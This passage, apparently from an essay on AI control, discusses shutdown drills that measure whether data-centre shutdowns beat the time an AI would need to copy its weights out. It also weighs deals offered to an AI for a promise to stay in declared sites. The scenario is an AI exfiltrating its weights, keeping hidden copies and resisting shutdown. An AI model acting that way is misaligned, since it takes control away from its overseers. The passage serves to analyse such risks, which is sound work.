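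If shutdowns in these drills consistently took less time than copying the weights out would, the timing condition would hold for the declared sites, and the remaining dispute would be about hidden copies and the AI's growth. If shutdowns took days even when the staff expected a drill, people would have little reason to offer the AI anything in return for a promise to stay in the data centres. Either result would go out of date, because shutdown times measured against this year's models would be a poor guide to how long people would need against next year's.
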